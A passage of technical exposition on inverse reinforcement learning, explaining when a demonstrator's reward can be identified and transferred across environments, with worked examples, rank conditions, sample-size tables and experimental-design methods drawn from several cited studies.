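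Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger version of this point. Some actions may have different next-state probabilities in the training environment and a new environment. Whatever the true reward r(s,a,s′), and whatever number we assign to each of these actions, some reward function fits the training data perfectly and gives each action its assigned number as its expected reward in the new environment.

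This happens because the training data determine only the average of an action's rewards over next states, weighted by the training probabilities. The new environment weights those rewards differently, and the training average doesn't limit what the new average can be. In the earlier example, an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and rewards of 102 and −100 fit the data as well as the true reward of 1 in both states. If the probability of the first state rises to 51%, the true average is still 1, but the average of the alternative rewards is 3.02. With larger rewards of opposite sign, the same small change could produce any average.

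The theorem covers all data computable from the action values, so it applies to noisy demonstrators at every temperature. It assumes the reward can vary with the next state, so it does not cover rewards of the form r(s,a).

Even for those rewards, potential shaping can prevent transfer. In the two-state example, one shaped reward gives −0.5 for staying in state 1, −1.5 for going from state 2 and 0 for the other two actions. Suppose the actions now swap effects, so that "stay" switches states and "go" keeps the agent in place, while each action keeps its own reward. Under the true reward, the best plan is to choose "stay" everywhere and collect 1 every second step. Under the shaped reward, the best action in state 1 is "go", which keeps the agent there forever with zero reward.

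### Two environments for a noisy demonstrator

The remedy is to observe the demonstrator in more than one environment. Each environment has its own family of shaping changes, which alter the reward without altering the demonstrator's behavior. A wrong reward fits all the observations only if it differs from the true reward by a change that belongs to every family. Cao and colleagues prove that two maximum causal entropy (MCE) demonstrators with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities determine the reward up to a constant, if the two families have only constants in common.

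Two discount factors are enough to recover the reward in the two-state example, and the algebra is simplest for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators. The gaps are 0.5 and 1.5 at γ = 0.5, and 0.25 and 1.25 at γ = 0.25. Each gap is an immediate difference in reward plus γD, where D is the difference between the values of the two states. D is the same at both discount factors because the best action in either state leads to state 2. Lowering γ by 0.25 lowers each gap by 0.25, so D must be 1. The immediate difference is therefore 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, which matches the true reward up to a constant.

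Cao and colleagues also tested this on a random problem with ten states and five actions. From one policy with γ = 0.95, their algorithm reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but found the wrong reward. When they added a second policy with γ = 0.25, it recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

Their condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as a test on a matrix. For each action a, the matrix has a block of rows

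[ I − γ₁P₁(a), I − γ₂P₂(a) ]

where P₁(a) and P₂(a) are the transition matrices for that action in the two environments. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1. The original and rewired versions of the two-state example pass, with rank 3. So did all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments that Rolland and colleagues tested, each with 18 states and five actions.

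Some problems fail the test no matter how many demonstrators the observer watches. If the state includes the wind direction and no action affects the wind, a bonus for northerly wind changes no decision. This need not harm transfer, since the bonus won't affect decisions in the new environment either. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for this case, which tests whether every reward that fits the observed environments also works in a particular new one. In a windy grid world with 400 states, demonstrations under four wind distributions were enough to train an optimal policy for one that no demonstrator had faced.

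### Environments that are too similar

A rank test gives a yes-or-no answer for exact data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how misleading that answer can be. In their example, the true reward is 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. Actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and almost none in the second, but the two environments together still pass the rank test. The reward with the opposite sign explains the first demonstrator's behavior perfectly and the second's almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do control the next state, an agent trained on that reversed reward falls 4.81 short of the best possible value. They therefore measure the angles between the two families of shaping changes, and guarantee that the recovered reward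 transfers to any environment if the families are far enough apart, given how accurate the data are.

Cao and colleagues make a related point about the linear equations behind their theorem. One side contains the unknown state values, and the other contains

α log( π₁(a|s) / π₂(a|s) )

where π₁ and π₂ are the two policies. The stability of the solution depends on the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest. (The smallest is always zero, because constants never affect behaviour.) In the two-state example this ratio is about 9 for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.25, and about 250 for 0.5 and 0.49.

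Low temperature makes the log-probabilities of rare actions hard to estimate, and the equations then magnify the errors. In the example the observer finds D by dividing the change in a gap by the change in γ. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.25, this multiplies any error by 4, and with 0.5 and 0.49 it multiplies the error by 100. The table shows roughly how many visits to state 1 the observer needs from each demonstrator to estimate D, whose true value is 1, with a standard error of 0.05:

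| Temperature α | Discount factors 0.5 and 0.25 | Discount factors 0.5 and 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15,000 | 10 million |
| 0.1 | 11,000 | 11 million |
| 0.05 | 350,000 | 400 million |
| 0.025 | 1.9 billion | 2 trillion |

At most temperatures, the values in the right column are about a thousand times those in the left, and the values in both columns grow exponentially down the table. A second environment therefore removes the ambiguity from reward shaping, but the observer still has to wait for the demonstrator's rare mistakes.

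### Chosen environments for an optimal demonstrator

With a noisy demonstrator, a second environment can be enough to determine the reward, because the policy reveals how much worse each action is than the best one. An optimal policy reveals only that unused actions are no better than the ones used, so a second environment adds inequalities instead of equations. If a reward satisfies all these inequalities, so does any positive multiple of it and, unless actions tie exactly, so does every reward close enough to it. Two environments therefore leave a whole region of possible rewards, which the observer has to narrow by choosing further environments well.

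Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how quickly experiments can recover a reward that depends only on the state. In each experiment, the observer can choose any transition probabilities and see the resulting optimal policy. They distinguish the ambiguity that further experiments could remove from the reward's scale and an added constant, which no experiment can determine.

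The observer first finds the best and worst states by letting the demonstrator choose between pairs of states. A single environment can hold many such pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. In every other state, the demonstrator then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. If the demonstrator prefers the gamble, the observer makes the best state a less likely outcome in the next experiment, and otherwise a more likely one. This binary search for the point of indifference runs for all states in parallel. For 1,000 states, the observer needs about 30 experiments to find every reward to within a thousandth of the range between worst and best.

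The same gambles would resolve the three-action example at zero temperature. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, the demonstrator prefers a gamble between 1 and 0 to a certain 0.8 only if the chance of winning exceeds 80%. An observer can infer the relative sizes of the gaps from the probability at which the demonstrator switches, but can't infer them at all from optimal behaviour in one environment.

Few observers can choose transition probabilities freely, so Amin and Singh also tested a weaker method in which the observer can only add walls to a ten-by-ten maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. A greedy algorithm looked for the maze guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27 over 20 simulations, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random.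 With a single maze, the lowest error was above 5.

### Rules and priors that pick one reward

Many algorithms use only one environment and add a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Rolland and colleagues list several families of these rules, including maximum-margin, maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods, and note that none is guaranteed to find the true reward. In Amin and Singh's framework, such a rule picks one point from the region of compatible rewards, which the next experiment may exclude.

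In the three-action example, Ng and Russell's maximum-margin program, with a small penalty on large rewards, gives the first action the highest permitted reward and the other two the same lower reward. These rewards therefore provide no basis for choosing between the other two actions if the first becomes unavailable.

A Bayesian observer starts with a prior distribution over rewards and multiplies it by the probability of the data under each one. Suppose the observer knows that the first action has a reward of 1 and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely for the other two. At α = 0.01, after 10,000 choices with no mistakes, the data have ruled out rewards above about 0.9 and left the rest of the prior almost unchanged. The average estimate is 0.45 for both actions, and the observer still gives each a 50% chance of being the better one. If the prior had favoured the third action,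 the estimates would favour it too. Keeping the whole distribution preserves this uncertainty, which selecting a single reward would hide.

If the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, common choices provide information about rare ones. An observer can estimate the weights wherever mistakes are frequent and use them to calculate gaps elsewhere. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states. The matrix for an unrestricted reward had rank 552, but identification requires 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, two demonstrators were enough to identify it exactly. The accuracy of the inferred rewards for rare actions then depends on how well the chosen features describe the true reward.

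### Collecting choices that are close

An observer who can influence the demonstrator's options, for example by adding a known payment to an action in the same units as the reward, can measure reward gaps without waiting for large mistakes. In the three-action example at α = 0.05, the gap between the first and third actions is 1, or 20α. Without a payment, measuring this gap to within 10% takes about 120 million choices between the two actions. With a payment of 1 for the third action, the demonstrator chooses each of the two half the time, and 100 choices determine the gap to within about 0.01.

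The observer doesn't know the right payment in advance but can find it by binary search, as in Amin and Singh's gambles. Away from the balance point, a nearly deterministic demonstrator gives a clear answer almost every time. If the gap is at most 2, about six halvings bring the payment within α of the right value when the temperature α is 0.05, and about eight when it is 0.01. Near the balance point, the standard error after n choices is 2α/√n, so a lower temperature gives a more precise estimate. Without a payment, by contrast, a gap is easiest to measure when it is about 2.4 times the temperature. At zero temperature, the payment at which the demonstrator switches equals the gap. Because the payment has a known size, this method also determines the scale of the reward, which gambles between states cannot do.

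Choosing the starting state can also help. In the two-state example at α = 0.1, an observer who can start the demonstrator in state 1 can see 600 choices there from 600 fresh starts. Otherwise, the observer would have to wait about two billion steps for the demonstrator to reach state 1 by mistake often enough.

Villin and colleagues automate the choice of environments for an MCE demonstrator. Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments to estimate the reward roughly, then repeatedly picks the one that would add the most information relative to what the observer already has. They prove that the worst-case loss from transferring the learned reward to any of these environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. The guarantee holds only once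 the observer has some information in every identifiable direction. If some mistake is rare in every available environment, the first phase must be exponentially long in 1/α. Including an environment where the mistaken action is nearly as good as the best one removes this requirement.

### Experiments with different demonstrators

Changing the demonstrator can also make choices more informative. In Chan and colleagues' simulations of small random decision problems, the most informative Boltzmann-rational demonstrator after 30 steps had a temperature of 0.1. Very noisy demonstrators were less informative, and the advantage of a well-chosen demonstrator over a perfectly rational one grew as the record got longer.

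Demonstrators that were too optimistic, or that treated all the possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely, led to even better inferences than demonstrators that acted with some randomness. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into a lane between two other cars. The driver's reward put one of four equally likely weights on keeping to a target speed, so identifying the weight takes two bits of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four weights and revealed less than 0.01 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake when the weight on speed was high, and revealed about one bit.

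Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task for a robot, but the observer would have to know about this bias. When their observer treated a systematically biased demonstrator as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had kept its prior. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to do better than treating the demonstrator as noisy.

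*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a method that learns the link between behaviour and reward from examples instead of assuming a formula. In simulated tasks where a robot arm reaches for a target, it worked with very noisy demonstrations, even when given only one. It did substantially better when the demonstrators were far from optimal but consistent, so that each goal still produced distinctive behaviour.
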